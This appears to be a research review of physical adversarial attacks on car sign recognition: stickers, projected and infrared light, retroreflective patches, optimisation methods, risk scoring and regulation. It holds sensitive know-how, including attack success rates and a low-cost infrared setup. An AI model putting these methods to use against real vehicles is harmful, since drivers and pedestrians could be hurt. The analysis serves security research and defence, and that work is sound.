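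The score for a printed pattern depends heavily on how long it takes to develop, as the trouble with GRAPHITE shows. If a team with similar skills develops a working pattern against a commercial car's sign recognition within a month, time adds 4 points, for a total of 24, which is still Low. If the work takes two months, time adds 17 points and the total becomes 37, well into Very low. The table below shows these results and how they change under other assumptions. The 5 points for partial knowledge come from Kühr and colleagues.

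| Assumption | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of a closed model, one month's work | 4 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| The same, two months' work | 17 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 37 | Very low |
| Architecture known, parameters unknown | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 18 | Medium |
| The manufacturer's model is public | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 13 | High |
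| Surrogate only, two months of trials on a rented car | 17 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 26 | Very low |
| Someone else has published a pattern that works on the car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |

If the model leaked or otherwise became public, the rating would move from Low to High without any change to the car. An attacker who uses a surrogate model avoids the 11 points for secret knowledge but may need more time for trials. A reusable pattern changes the rating most, because its first author has already done the difficult work and anyone who copies it needs only a printer and a few minutes at the sign.

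Kühr and colleagues gave the 2017 stickers an overall risk value of 2 out of 5, but the value would be 4 if feasibility were rated High and the impact stayed major. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to watch for published patterns that work on their cars and to re-rate the risk when one appears.

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, report a similar jump for a different kind of attack. They simulated an intruder who already has access to a car's internal network and falsifies its lane position. When the intruder needed confidential design data, the attack scored 21, or Low. They then found a way to learn enough from recorded network traffic, and the score fell to 8, or High, with practically the same effect on the car.

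### What the score leaves out

The ratings are less exact than they look, because engineers could reasonably disagree about whether information is "confidential" or "strictly confidential". Kühr and colleagues gave 11 points for white-box knowledge, whereas ud din and Ahmed gave 7 for confidential design data. With 7 points for knowledge, the 2017 stickers would score 16 and move up to Medium.

The five factors also don't include the chance that an attack fails or that someone notices it. Ud din and Ahmed found that the standard's example method gave the maximum risk value both to attacks that intrusion detectors caught easily and to one they almost always missed. They proposed multiplying the risk value by the share of the attack that goes undetected.

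Feasibility scores based on effort can also mislead for altered signs, because a print that fools one car model in fifty takes as much effort to put up as one that fools them all. If an engineer counts an attack developed on a surrogate model as needing no knowledge and little time, it will score as highly feasible even if it rarely works on the target car. The score is meaningful only if the time includes all the trials needed to find a pattern that works.

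### Do the rules for cars cover an altered road?

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity risk management a condition of approval for new cars in the countries that apply it. These include EU members and Japan, but not the United States. According to ud din and Ahmed's summary of the regulation, manufacturers must show that they identify, assess and manage cybersecurity risks during development and production and after sale.

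The regulation doesn't list altered road signs among its threats. Annex 5 does include manipulating the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet used to tamper with a sensor connected to the gearbox. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include an altered sign. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, so a manufacturer could argue that it doesn't cover a sticker on a pole.

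ISO 21448, another voluntary standard, deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. A camera that misreads a faded or dirty sign is a typical case. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it doesn't cover deliberate manipulation. However, a car that copes better with dirt and graffiti may also resist some adversarial stickers.

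The EU AI Act addresses these attacks most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against "adversarial examples", meaning inputs designed to make a model err, and doesn't limit these to digital files. But Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by EU vehicle-approval law from most of the Act, including Article 15. Article 15 therefore affects carmakers only indirectly, through the European Commission, which must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

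## Why use a subtle alteration when a sign can simply be removed?

Anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes less effort than computing and printing a pattern. Gilmer and colleagues used this comparison to question whether doctored signs are a realistic security problem.

They consider an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. This attacker doesn't need a subtle change and can scratch the sign, put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of a different sign or push it over. They point out that even the stickers used in 2017 were far from subtle.

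Crude methods are also easier and more reliable. Computing an adversarial pattern takes expertise, and the pattern may not fool the vision model in a particular car. Knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light, from any angle and against any model because the camera has no sign left to detect.

Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and detectors overlook some signs in perfect condition. A car that stays safe in those cases should also stay safe when an attacker hides a sign. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny malicious changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

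Most of this argument holds up, but removing a sign may not work against every model, since a car's detailed map may show that a stop sign belongs at the junction. The map would be just as effective against a sticker that hides the sign from the model, so it doesn't make the sticker a better choice. The point about missing signs is weaker, because preparing for missing information doesn't protect a car from false information. A car can cope with a missing stop sign by approaching every junction cautiously, but that caution doesn't help if it detects a stop sign on an open road or misreads a 30 km/h limit as 80.

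### How much concealment does an attacker need?

Gilmer and colleagues use the stop-sign example in a wider criticism of papers on defences. In these papers, the attacker is usually assumed to receive an ordinary image and to be allowed to change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues set out a five-level scale of concealment and looked for a realistic case of each level.

| Constraint | What the attacker may do | Example |
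|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | Cropping or refilming a pay-per-view boxing match to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Create anything that looks genuine to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and human guards |
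| Content-constrained input | Create anything that carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Create anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

They could not find a compelling example of a real product or service where the attack had to be indistinguishable. They conceded that a less noticeable attack might be easier to deny or stay in use longer. But an attacker who can't make an indistinguishable change can settle for a visible one.

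Stickers that leave the word STOP readable are a content-preserving change to the sign, while knocking the sign over is at the unconstrained end of the range of attacks. An attacker who only wants a crash has no reason to accept the tighter constraint, so an attacker would need some other goal to choose a sticker.

### What can a subtle change do that removal can't?

One reason is that an altered sign can last longer, because nobody replaces a sign that looks intact. The extra time helps the attacker only if the pattern works often enough. In the earlier example, 500 cars with automated features pass a junction each day and a pattern affects 1% of them. If a crew replaces a missing sign after two days, 1,000 of these cars will have passed with no sign to read. The pattern would have to stay up for 200 days to affect as many, or four days if it affected half the cars.

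Deniability is a weaker reason to alter a sign subtly than it sounds, because a computed pattern is plainly deliberate once someone recognises it, while the cause of a fallen sign can stay unclear, as in the Florida case. A simpler sticker would be easier to explain away. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that a plain black or white sticker in the right place can make a classifier misread a street sign, with up to 90% confidence in the wrong answer. But the researchers added the stickers digitally to Street View images and tested them on LISA-CNN, one of the small classifiers that are unusually easy to fool.

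A subtly altered sign that people can still read affects only machines. This could suit an extortionist who wants a robotaxi company's cars to fail while human drivers carry on. It is much less useful against a car with driver assistance, because the driver can read the sign and brake, a safeguard that removing the sign would eliminate.

Some attackers may want to affect only one car. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) write in *SLAP* that a sticker is equivalent to removing or covering the sign, because passing cars miss it continuously, and that passengers may become suspicious when car after car fails to stop. They propose a projector instead, which the attacker can switch on for the chosen car and off afterwards. A bag over the sign could also be temporary, but every driver who passed in the meantime would lose the sign. The projector has an advantage here, although the attacker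 has to know when the target is coming.

The clearest advantage of an alteration is that it can make a car see something that isn't there, whereas removal can only hide a real sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues note that an appearing attack can make a car see a stop sign wherever the attacker chooses. As the earlier calculation showed, a car that remembers every detection is also more exposed to false signs than to hidden ones.

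An attacker who wants cars to detect a false sign can also simply put up a stolen stop sign or a good copy, which should work on any car that recognises stop signs. Gilmer and colleagues mention that shops already sell shirts with speed limit signs printed on them. A computed pattern is better than a counterfeit only if cars detect a sign in it and people don't, so that no driver obeys it and nobody thinks of taking it down.

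### Do people notice altered signs?

Researchers often make their patterns hard to see by limiting how much the pixels may change. Gilmer and colleagues object that such limits are a poor measure of what people perceive, since shifting a whole picture by one pixel changes the pixel values a great deal but hardly anyone would notice. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) tried to make its alterations less perceptible by tailoring them to speed limit signs. Experiments with people would be needed to show whether they overlook the altered signs.

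Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, asked 50 people to rate how natural various signs looked on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning less natural. The scenes varied in distance and time of day, and showed the signs from drivers' and pedestrians' viewpoints. Unaltered signs averaged 1.81, and the team's own patches, which match the colour of the sign, averaged 2.04. Earlier sticker attacks scored between 3.69 and 4.19, so people readily noticed something odd about them.

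*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a survey of 121 people about images meant to make a car see a false sign. The researchers asked whether each image was likely to appear in daily life, because asking whether it looked malicious might have influenced the answers. They also checked whether people recognised the sign that the car was supposed to see. With one earlier method, which included the word STOP, 68% of participants identified a stop sign, so the result was more like a fake sign than a message only a machine could read.

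Both surveys asked people to look at images and judge them, whereas drivers have to attend to other things. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether someone spots a change depends on how long they have and whether they are looking for one. The ratings therefore probably overstate how many drivers would notice a sticker in traffic.

Noticing a sticker also doesn't get it removed. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that pedestrians or road staff may take visible stickers down immediately, but give no figures on how quickly this happens. The Florida case suggests that it can take longer, since none of the witnesses who noticed the fallen sign reported it.

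Routine maintenance might not catch a sticker quickly either. US road agencies must have a method for keeping signs reflective enough to read at night. Some have inspectors check signs by headlight, while others replace signs at a set age. An inspector could spot a large sticker, but replacing signs by age doesn't require anyone to look at them in the meantime. If visible stickers often survive for weeks, making them subtle would do little to help them last longer.

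### Patterns of light

Several teams have tried to avoid leaving a visible mark. Their methods differ in what people can see, what stays at the scene and which cameras are vulnerable.

Lovisotto and colleagues project a computed pattern of coloured light onto a stop sign. Because the sign's red surface changes the projected colours, they first filmed how different colours looked on it and used the recordings to predict what a camera would see. The method needs dim surroundings. The team estimates that an office projector can add about 2,000 lux, a measure of the light falling on a surface, to one square metre. A sunny day provides about 18,000 lux, which would wash the pattern out.

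People can also see the projection in the dim conditions that suit the attack, though it leaves no mark on the sign once the projector is off. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) describes the light from such projectors as far from stealthy.

Infrared light avoids this problem because people can't see it. Camera sensors can detect it, so most cameras have a filter that blocks it. Some car cameras omit the filter to improve night vision. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, say that manufacturers seldom disclose which cameras have the filter, but that, to the researchers' knowledge, the Tesla Model 3's cameras do not.

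Sato and colleagues aimed an infrared laser at a sign from up to 25 metres away. The reflection causes the error by appearing in the camera's image as a purple or orange mark. Zimmer and colleagues used an infrared lamp and a pattern printed on transparent film, and their equipment cost less than US$50. With their method, an attacker can try to cause a particular mistake, such as a stop sign being read as a speed limit. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, mounted a small spinning blade with infrared lights in front of a sign. A camera with a long enough exposure records the moving lights as a solid shape, so the device works at night or in dim light but not in bright daylight.

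Tsuruoka and colleagues used the approaching car's headlights instead of a light source of their own. Their patches are retroreflective, so they send light back towards its source, as road signs do. By day, a white patch on a white part of the sign blends in. At night, it reflects the headlights differently from the surface around it, and the camera records a sign with an altered pattern.

| Method | Test conditions | Success against research models |
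|---|---|---|
| Visible projection (Lovisotto and colleagues) | Stop sign in varied light, angles and distances | Up to 99%, in dim light |
| Infrared laser (Sato and colleagues) | Outdoors, car moving at up to 13 km/h, no infrared filter | At least 80.5% |
| Infrared lamp and film (Zimmer and colleagues) | Outdoors, car moving at 10 and 30 km/h, no infrared filter | 80–99% of frames, depending on the intended error and speed |
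| Spinning infrared display (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues) | Indoor car park, five drives at up to 10 km/h, no infrared filter | 23–98% of frames, depending on the model and drive |
| Retroreflective patches (Tsuruoka and colleagues) | Headlights on, car moving at 5 to 25 km/h | 28–100% of frames, depending on the sign, model, speed and distance |

The infrared results depend heavily on the camera lacking an infrared filter. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues photographed their display using the same type of sensor with and without the filter. Two classifiers misread every image taken without it and correctly read every image taken with it. A manufacturer can therefore stop the attack by adding a cheap, well-known part, though this would somewhat reduce night vision. Fitting the filter to cars already on the road would be harder.

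Bright light also limits these methods. Zimmer and colleagues describe their conditions as bright, but their test sites averaged about 1,000 lux, a small fraction of the light on a sunny day. The retroreflective patches on stop signs worked well only below about 900 lux, a level the team measured roughly 20 minutes before sunset. Those on speed limit signs still worked at 4,000 lux. Tunnels and heavy cloud can also make it dark enough for the patches to work.

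Tsuruoka and colleagues tested manufacturers' own recognition systems, which neither Zimmer and colleagues nor Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues did. They drove two 2024 models towards a 30 km/h sign at 5 km/h, each 20 times with the patches and 20 without. The Toyota Yaris recognised the clean sign in 19 runs and the altered one in 8. The Nissan e-Note recognised the clean sign in 18 runs and the altered one in 5. The drops are too large to be explained by chance, but the cars were moving at walking pace and the test used only one type of sign.

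Removing the sign could also have caused most of these two cars' errors. In the example the team shows, the Yaris kept displaying the earlier limit of 50 km/h, as it would have with no new sign to read. The Nissan displayed 60 km/h, which removal could not have caused. The team counted a run as a success if the car failed to recognise the sign, so the success rates don't show how often a car displayed a wrong number.

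None of the methods combines every advantage. Retroreflective patches can stay in place without the attacker, but they respond to the headlights of any passing car, so they can't target a particular one. Lamps and lasers can target a single car, but someone has to install equipment near the road. Zimmer and colleagues placed theirs two metres from the sign and suggest hiding it behind a bush or junction box. The spinning display sits on the sign itself. Its light is invisible, but its motor and blades can be seen, and a road crew is unlikely to mistake a motor and battery for graffiti.

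*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack meant to combine a lasting mark with control over timing. The attacker paints a sign with fluorescent ink that stays invisible until ultraviolet light makes it glow. The researchers report a success rate of at least 96.72% against five common defences. The attacker must reach the sign in advance and then light it as the target approaches, so the method has the access problems of both stickers and projectors.

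### Is it an excuse that a person would be fooled too?

Removing a sign misleads human drivers as well as cars, so it doesn't show that automation has made the road more vulnerable. Manufacturers can use the same reasoning to answer criticism about some altered signs. The camera supplier Mobileye has argued that a change that could also confuse a person isn't an adversarial attack. Judging that defence would mean comparing how people and cars respond to the same signs.

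In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) compare human and automated drivers under attack. For each level of automation from 1 to 5, they rate how easy the car is to attack, how quickly the driver or system responds and recovers, and how well it adapts. They expect attacks to become easier as cars automate more tasks, at least when the attacker only wants to disrupt the car rather than cause a specific error. They also expect highly automated cars to recover faster and to learn from attacks.

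These ratings are the team's judgements, based on earlier research, in a paper labelled as work in progress. The team did not test them by driving past altered signs. Cars may also not learn from attacks as expected, because somebody must first recognise the attacks, and a misread sign looks like an ordinary fault. However, the team observes that patterns transferred from a surrogate model often do worse than simple image changes that require no access to a model's internals, which supports Gilmer and colleagues.

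Comparing cars with people is fair when the question is whether automation adds a new danger. If most people would read an altered 30 sign as an 80, the sign is a hazard for everyone, and it would be odd to blame only the camera. The road authority needs to replace the sign whatever cars are on the road. The survey in which 68% of people saw a stop sign is a useful model because it measured what people read instead of relying on guesses by researchers or a manufacturer.

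A fair comparison between a person and a car also has to include what each would do after misreading the sign. A person who reads 80 on a narrow residential street will probably doubt the sign and keep driving slowly, while a car may act on it unless its map or other software contradicts the camera. A manufacturer that points only to the ambiguous digits has not accounted for this difference.

People also differ from each other in ways that cars with the same software do not. If one driver in ten misreads a sign, the other nine still drive correctly, and their behaviour may alert the tenth. A pattern that reliably fools one car can fool every car of that model that passes in similar conditions, so the cars' errors can happen together even if each car is no more likely to make an error than a person.

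For infrared patterns the defence fails completely. The driver sees an ordinary stop sign, and only the camera sees anything else.

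## Does an altered sign still fool the camera as the car approaches?

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera films the sign at many sizes and angles. To hide the sign from the car, the same alteration has to work in most of those frames. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any printed pattern could do that.

### What happens to a pattern on its way to the neural network

The farther away a sign is, the less of its detail a camera captures. If a camera records images 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a stop sign 75 cm across is about 125 pixels wide at 10 metres but only 21 at 60 metres. At 60 metres, a 10 cm sticker is less than three pixels wide, so any fine pattern on it merges into one or two average colours. Some detectors also shrink the image before processing it, which removes more detail.

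*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* reports that the attack failed in poor light, at long distances and at sharp angles, where the camera clearly recorded the sign's shape, main colour and lettering but not the attack pattern.

Other obstacles change the pattern the camera sees. A sign seen from the side looks narrower, which squeezes the pattern. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and they shift some of the colours they do print. Sunlight changes the colours again, and glare can hide them. Motion blur smears the pattern, especially when the sign is close and moves quickly across the image, or when dim light forces a longer exposure.

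Most of these conditions also make an ordinary sign harder to detect. If a detector misses an altered sign at 50 metres, the pattern may not be the cause. A convincing test therefore has to include an unaltered sign filmed under the same conditions.

### The case that moving cameras defeat the attack

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that distance would protect self-driving cars from altered signs. They took 180 photographs of stop signs, cropped the first 100 to the sign and altered the crops with three standard digital methods. They printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, the team treated these distances as equivalent to a few metres on the road. They then ran YOLO,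 a widely used detector, on the photographs.

The main measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that no longer worked once printed and photographed. For the iterative method, which builds up a pattern in many small steps, the rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

The detector was struggling even without an attack, however.

| Distance | Clean prints detected | Altered prints detected (iterative method) | Destruction rate |
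|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 65% | 29% | 32% |
| 1.5 m | 28% | 27% | 86% |

The pattern cut detections by more than half close up but made almost no difference further away, where YOLO missed 72% of the signs even without the pattern. The destruction rates match 21 out of 65 signs close up and 24 out of 28 further away, which suggests that the team counted only signs whose clean version YOLO had detected at that distance. That is a fair way to count, but the 86% would then be based on only 28 small paper signs.

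Some patterns didn't weaken with distance. Lu and colleagues also computed patterns against a classifier and tested them on YOLO. With the simplest method, YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the clean signs. The team thought this was because these patterns were coarser and so easier to see from further away. They concluded that a pattern works best at one particular distance and loses strength at others.

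The researchers also drove a car towards larger prints attached to a real stop sign. The detector rarely misread them. In one case, it labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

The attack was weak, as the researchers acknowledged. It tried to change all the detector's outputs at once, including many that had nothing to do with the stop sign. The experiments therefore showed that existing attacks were fragile, but not that a better one would fail.

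About a week later, OpenAI published a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017). Athalye confirmed that ordinary attacks are fragile, because enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% restored the correct label. But he also produced pictures that kept fooling a classifier when he resized, rotated and shifted them. This showed that an attacker who expects the view to change can prepare for it, but it didn't settle what would happen on a road, because the pictures were digital and the target was a classifier.

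### Optimising over many views

The technique behind the reply is called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for a picture that works well on average across many simulated views, instead of one that works in a single view. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the problem in a form equivalent to this:

$$\max_{x'} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big]$$

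- *x* is the original picture and *x′* is the altered one that the computer is searching for.
- *t* is one simulated change of view, such as making the picture smaller, darker or tilted. *T* is the whole range of changes that the attacker prepares for, including how often each occurs.
- *P(y\* | t(x′))* is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong label, *y\**, when it receives the altered picture in that view. Taking the logarithm penalises views in which this probability is very low.
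- *E* means the average over views drawn from *T*.
- *d* measures how different the altered and original pictures look in the same view, and *λ* sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack.

The first half of the formula rewards patterns that produce the wrong label in many views, and the second half penalises visible changes. The average over every possible view can't be calculated, so the computer picks a few views at random, adjusts the picture to improve the score on those views, and repeats.

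The result depends on *T*, the range of simulated views. The method doesn't guarantee that the attack will work outside that range, and a wider range generally requires a more visible change. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and photographed it 100 times from many sides. A classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two. But the longest camera distance in their simulation was only 20% greater than the shortest, whereas a sign appears to grow sixfold as a car approaches from 60 metres to 10 metres away.

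### The stop-sign stickers and the missing detector

Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers with a related method called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It also averages over many views, but some of these are photographs of real signs, because simulations can miss physical effects. It confines the pattern to chosen areas of the sign and penalises colours that a printer would reproduce badly.

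The best-known stickers made the classifier output the intended label, "Speed Limit 45", in all 15 laboratory photographs, taken from 1.5 to 12 metres away at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the road test, the team drove towards the sign from about 76 metres away at up to 32 km/h and checked every tenth frame. The classifier output the intended label in 84.8% of those frames, whereas it labelled an unaltered sign correctly every time.

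Some of the laboratory successes were narrow. From one position, the classifier assigned a probability of 37% to "Speed Limit 45" and 31% to "Stop". A different set of stickers, spelling LOVE and HATE, produced the intended label in only two thirds of the photographs.

The larger limitation is that the classifier never had to find the sign, because the researchers first cropped each image by hand. The sign therefore filled most of the picture and hardly changed in size or position as the camera got closer, though distance still reduced the detail. When the researchers cropped the images less precisely, the share given the intended label fell to 70%, but the classifier was still wrong in 90% of cases.

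In October 2017, the Illinois team's main objection was that the altered signs didn't fool object detectors. For *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the published photographs and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The team argued that a detector places its boxes imprecisely, so a pattern would also have to work wherever the sign fell within the box. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical sign that could fool a detector, and left open whether one could.

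That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for a small classifier, and the test checked whether they also fooled two quite different models, which is harder. It couldn't show what someone with white-box access to a detector could do.

### How researchers came to fool detectors

Two months later, three of the same Illinois researchers succeeded. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised patterns against Faster R-CNN, using frames from videos shot by cameras approaching stop signs. All three patterns fooled the detector when added to videos digitally. The researchers then printed the patterns, stuck them onto a real sign and drove past.

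The two milder patterns had little effect once printed. The detector found one sign in 65% of frames and the other in 43%, compared with 58% and 48% for the clean signs filmed alongside them. The most extreme pattern worked better. The detector found that sign in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the clean sign. The clean signs were smaller and therefore harder to detect, so the comparison probably understates the patterns' effect.

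The background also strongly affected detection. With sky behind the sign, the detector missed a bright version of the extreme pattern in all 28 distant frames, but it missed the clean sign in every distant frame too. Close up, it found the altered sign in 22 of 24 frames. Small stickers, which would be more practical for an attacker, worked only occasionally, even when the researchers added them digitally.

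The sticker team was working on detectors at the same time. It announced a successful attack on YOLO in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) and gave the details in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). The first patterns failed whenever the sign moved to a different part of the image, so the team added random positions and rotations to the simulated views. It also made the patterns smoother, because pixelated ones lost their effect with distance.

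With the new stickers, YOLO missed the sign in 85% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. In the same kind of test, Faster R-CNN, which the team had not designed the stickers to fool, missed it in 58.9% of frames indoors and 18.9% outdoors. Filming began only about 9 metres from the sign, where a car travelling at 30 mph would already be too close to stop.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, ran a more convincing test. They used expectation over transformation to design altered signs that would fool Faster R-CNN, put an altered sign next to an ordinary one in a car park, and drove towards both from about 60 metres. The detector found the ordinary sign in every frame. It recognised one altered sign in 1 of 405 frames, and two others in 0 of 445 and 0 of 367. Distance and blur can't explain those misses, because both signs were in the same video.

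This success required conspicuous patterns. Chen and colleagues left the word STOP intact but heavily altered the red area around it. One strong pattern made the detector report a person in 87% of indoor test positions, while a fainter version did so in 13%. The patterns were also less reliable at 60 degrees, an angle the team had not simulated. They often failed against other detectors, too. Six of seven others found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of the pattern designed to cause any error rather than a specific one.

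Zhao and colleagues then tested at distances of up to 25 metres, at angles of up to 60 degrees, and at a more realistic speed. The table compares the tests that filmed an approach to the sign.

| Test | Target | Approach | Frames in which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | Classifier, with signs cropped by hand | From 76 m, up to 32 km/h | 84.8% |
| Extreme pattern (Lu and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | Drive-by | 63%, but the clean sign was also missed in 26% |
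| Stickers outdoors (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*) | YOLO v2 | From 9 m | 63.5% |
| Strong patterns (Chen and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | From 60 m, 8–24 km/h | Over 99% |
| Hiding attack (Zhao and colleagues) | YOLO v3 | From 25 m, 30 km/h | 72% on a straight road, 60% when turning at a junction |

All five attacks used knowledge of the target model. The tests settled the central question of the 2017 dispute by showing that a printed pattern can fool a known detector for most of a slow approach. The Illinois team was right that standard digital attacks are fragile and that classifiers are much easier to fool than detectors. Its suggestion that physical attacks might be just a curiosity was wrong, as its own later work helped to show.

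### What is still difficult

Hiding a sign gets harder as the car approaches, because the sign becomes clearer to the detector. The attack by Zhao and colleagues worked in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but 70% at 10 to 15 metres. By contrast, their appearing attack worked best at short range, where the camera could record the pattern in detail. To extend its range, they combined two patterns in one poster, one for long distances and one for short.

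Testing indoors and testing signs without poles also overstate how well an attack works on a street. The same team's hiding attack on YOLO v3 succeeded in 92.4% of frames indoors and 53% outdoors. The outdoor figure rose to 76.6% when the sign had no pole, probably because it then looked less like the signs the detector was trained on.

Speed mattered less in their tests. On a straight road, the hiding attack worked in 75% of frames at 6 km/h and 72% at 30 km/h. But none of the teams in the table reported driving faster than about 32 km/h, so their results are weak evidence about main roads, where blur is greater and the car has to detect signs from further away.

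Newer attacks still become less effective with distance, though not against every model. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested a false stop sign on several detectors. The success rate against one detector fell from 93% at 10 to 15 metres to 44% at 15 to 20 metres, but it stayed at 100% against two others. A single success rate for the car's whole approach can hide these differences between distances and detectors.

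Some recent tests also repeat the weaknesses of the 2017 experiments. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), patterns around the edge of a sign became less effective as the camera moved away. The researchers attributed this partly to printing the signs on A4 paper, a shortcut the Illinois team had also taken. They also designed the patterns for GTSRB-CNN, an easily fooled classifier.

Simulating more conditions is only a partial solution. Zimmer and colleagues included perspective, distance, rotation, misalignment and motion blur when designing their infrared attack, but kept the simulation simple. They explain that if the simulated changes are too complex, it becomes hard to find any pattern that works.

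Lighting is particularly hard to simulate because it depends on the surface, the weather and the surroundings. *R-PGA* (2026), which designs patterns to hide whole vehicles from detectors, uses a detailed 3D model of the scene with adjustable lighting. It also optimises the pattern for the viewing conditions in which it performs worst. These steps may narrow the gap between results in simulation and on the road for a camera and detector that the attacker can study.

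## Does a detection error change what the car does?

A car can miss a stop sign in most camera frames and still stop at it, as long as it detects the sign while it has room to brake. A pattern that makes the detector miss the sign in 70% of frames may therefore not change what the car does, if the other 30% come while the car can still stop in time.

### How few detections a car needs

The tracker links detections from frame to frame. It starts a track once the detector has found an object in a set number of consecutive frames, and deletes the track after a larger number of consecutive misses. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for starting a track and two seconds for deleting one. At 30 frames a second, that means 6 detections and 60 misses.

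Take a car travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, that can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Ignoring any delay before the brakes act, its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 15 \text{ metres}$$

where *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking rate. The car travels 2.7 metres in 6 frames and 27 metres in 60. If the detector finds the sign in every frame between 18 and 15 metres, the car registers it in time, whatever happened further away. If the car has already registered the sign, the attacker needs the track to lapse before the 15-metre point, so the last detection must come at least 42 metres from the sign. Misses closer than 15 metres come too late to matter, as long as the track lasts until the car has stopped.

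Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack that merely erases an object must work in over 98% of frames, because a single detection restarts the count of misses. That figure applies only to an object the car is already tracking, and no published attack came close to it on the road. If the pattern works from the moment the sign comes into view, the attacker needs a much lower success rate, because they only have to prevent six detections in a row. If a pattern had a 50% chance of working in each frame, independently of the others, the detector would find the sign in all of any given six frames only 1.6% of the time. The most important part of the approach is therefore between the distance at which the detector first finds an unaltered sign and the braking point.

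### Testing published attacks on a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks could make a whole driving system run a stop sign. For each of four detectors, they chose the attack that had worked best against it. These were the stickers from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, the patterns by Zhao and colleagues, and the patterns from a 2022 paper, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None of the original teams could supply code, so the researchers rebuilt two attacks and printed images that Zhao's team had shared. Their rebuilt stickers hid the sign in 61.0% of frames in the original outdoor set-up, close to the published 63.5%.

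The team put full-size prints beside a road on sunny days and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each range.

They then used these rates in a simulator, where a car drove towards a stop sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. In every frame, the simulator dropped the sign from the detector's output with the probability measured for the car's distance from the sign. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo, and a speed controller of the kind used in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program.

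The car never crossed the stop line, although one attack had a 71.2% success rate against the detector. An attack can fail to affect the car because the detector can still find the sign in most frames before the car has to brake. With the pattern by Zhao and colleagues, YOLO v3 detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures about 11 frames over those five metres, so the detector misses the sign in about one of them.

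The 71.2% also overstates how well the stickers worked on the detector, because it is a plain average over the nine distance ranges and YOLO v2 found no clean signs beyond 20 metres. The last column below shows the team's figures for clean signs, averaged in the same way.

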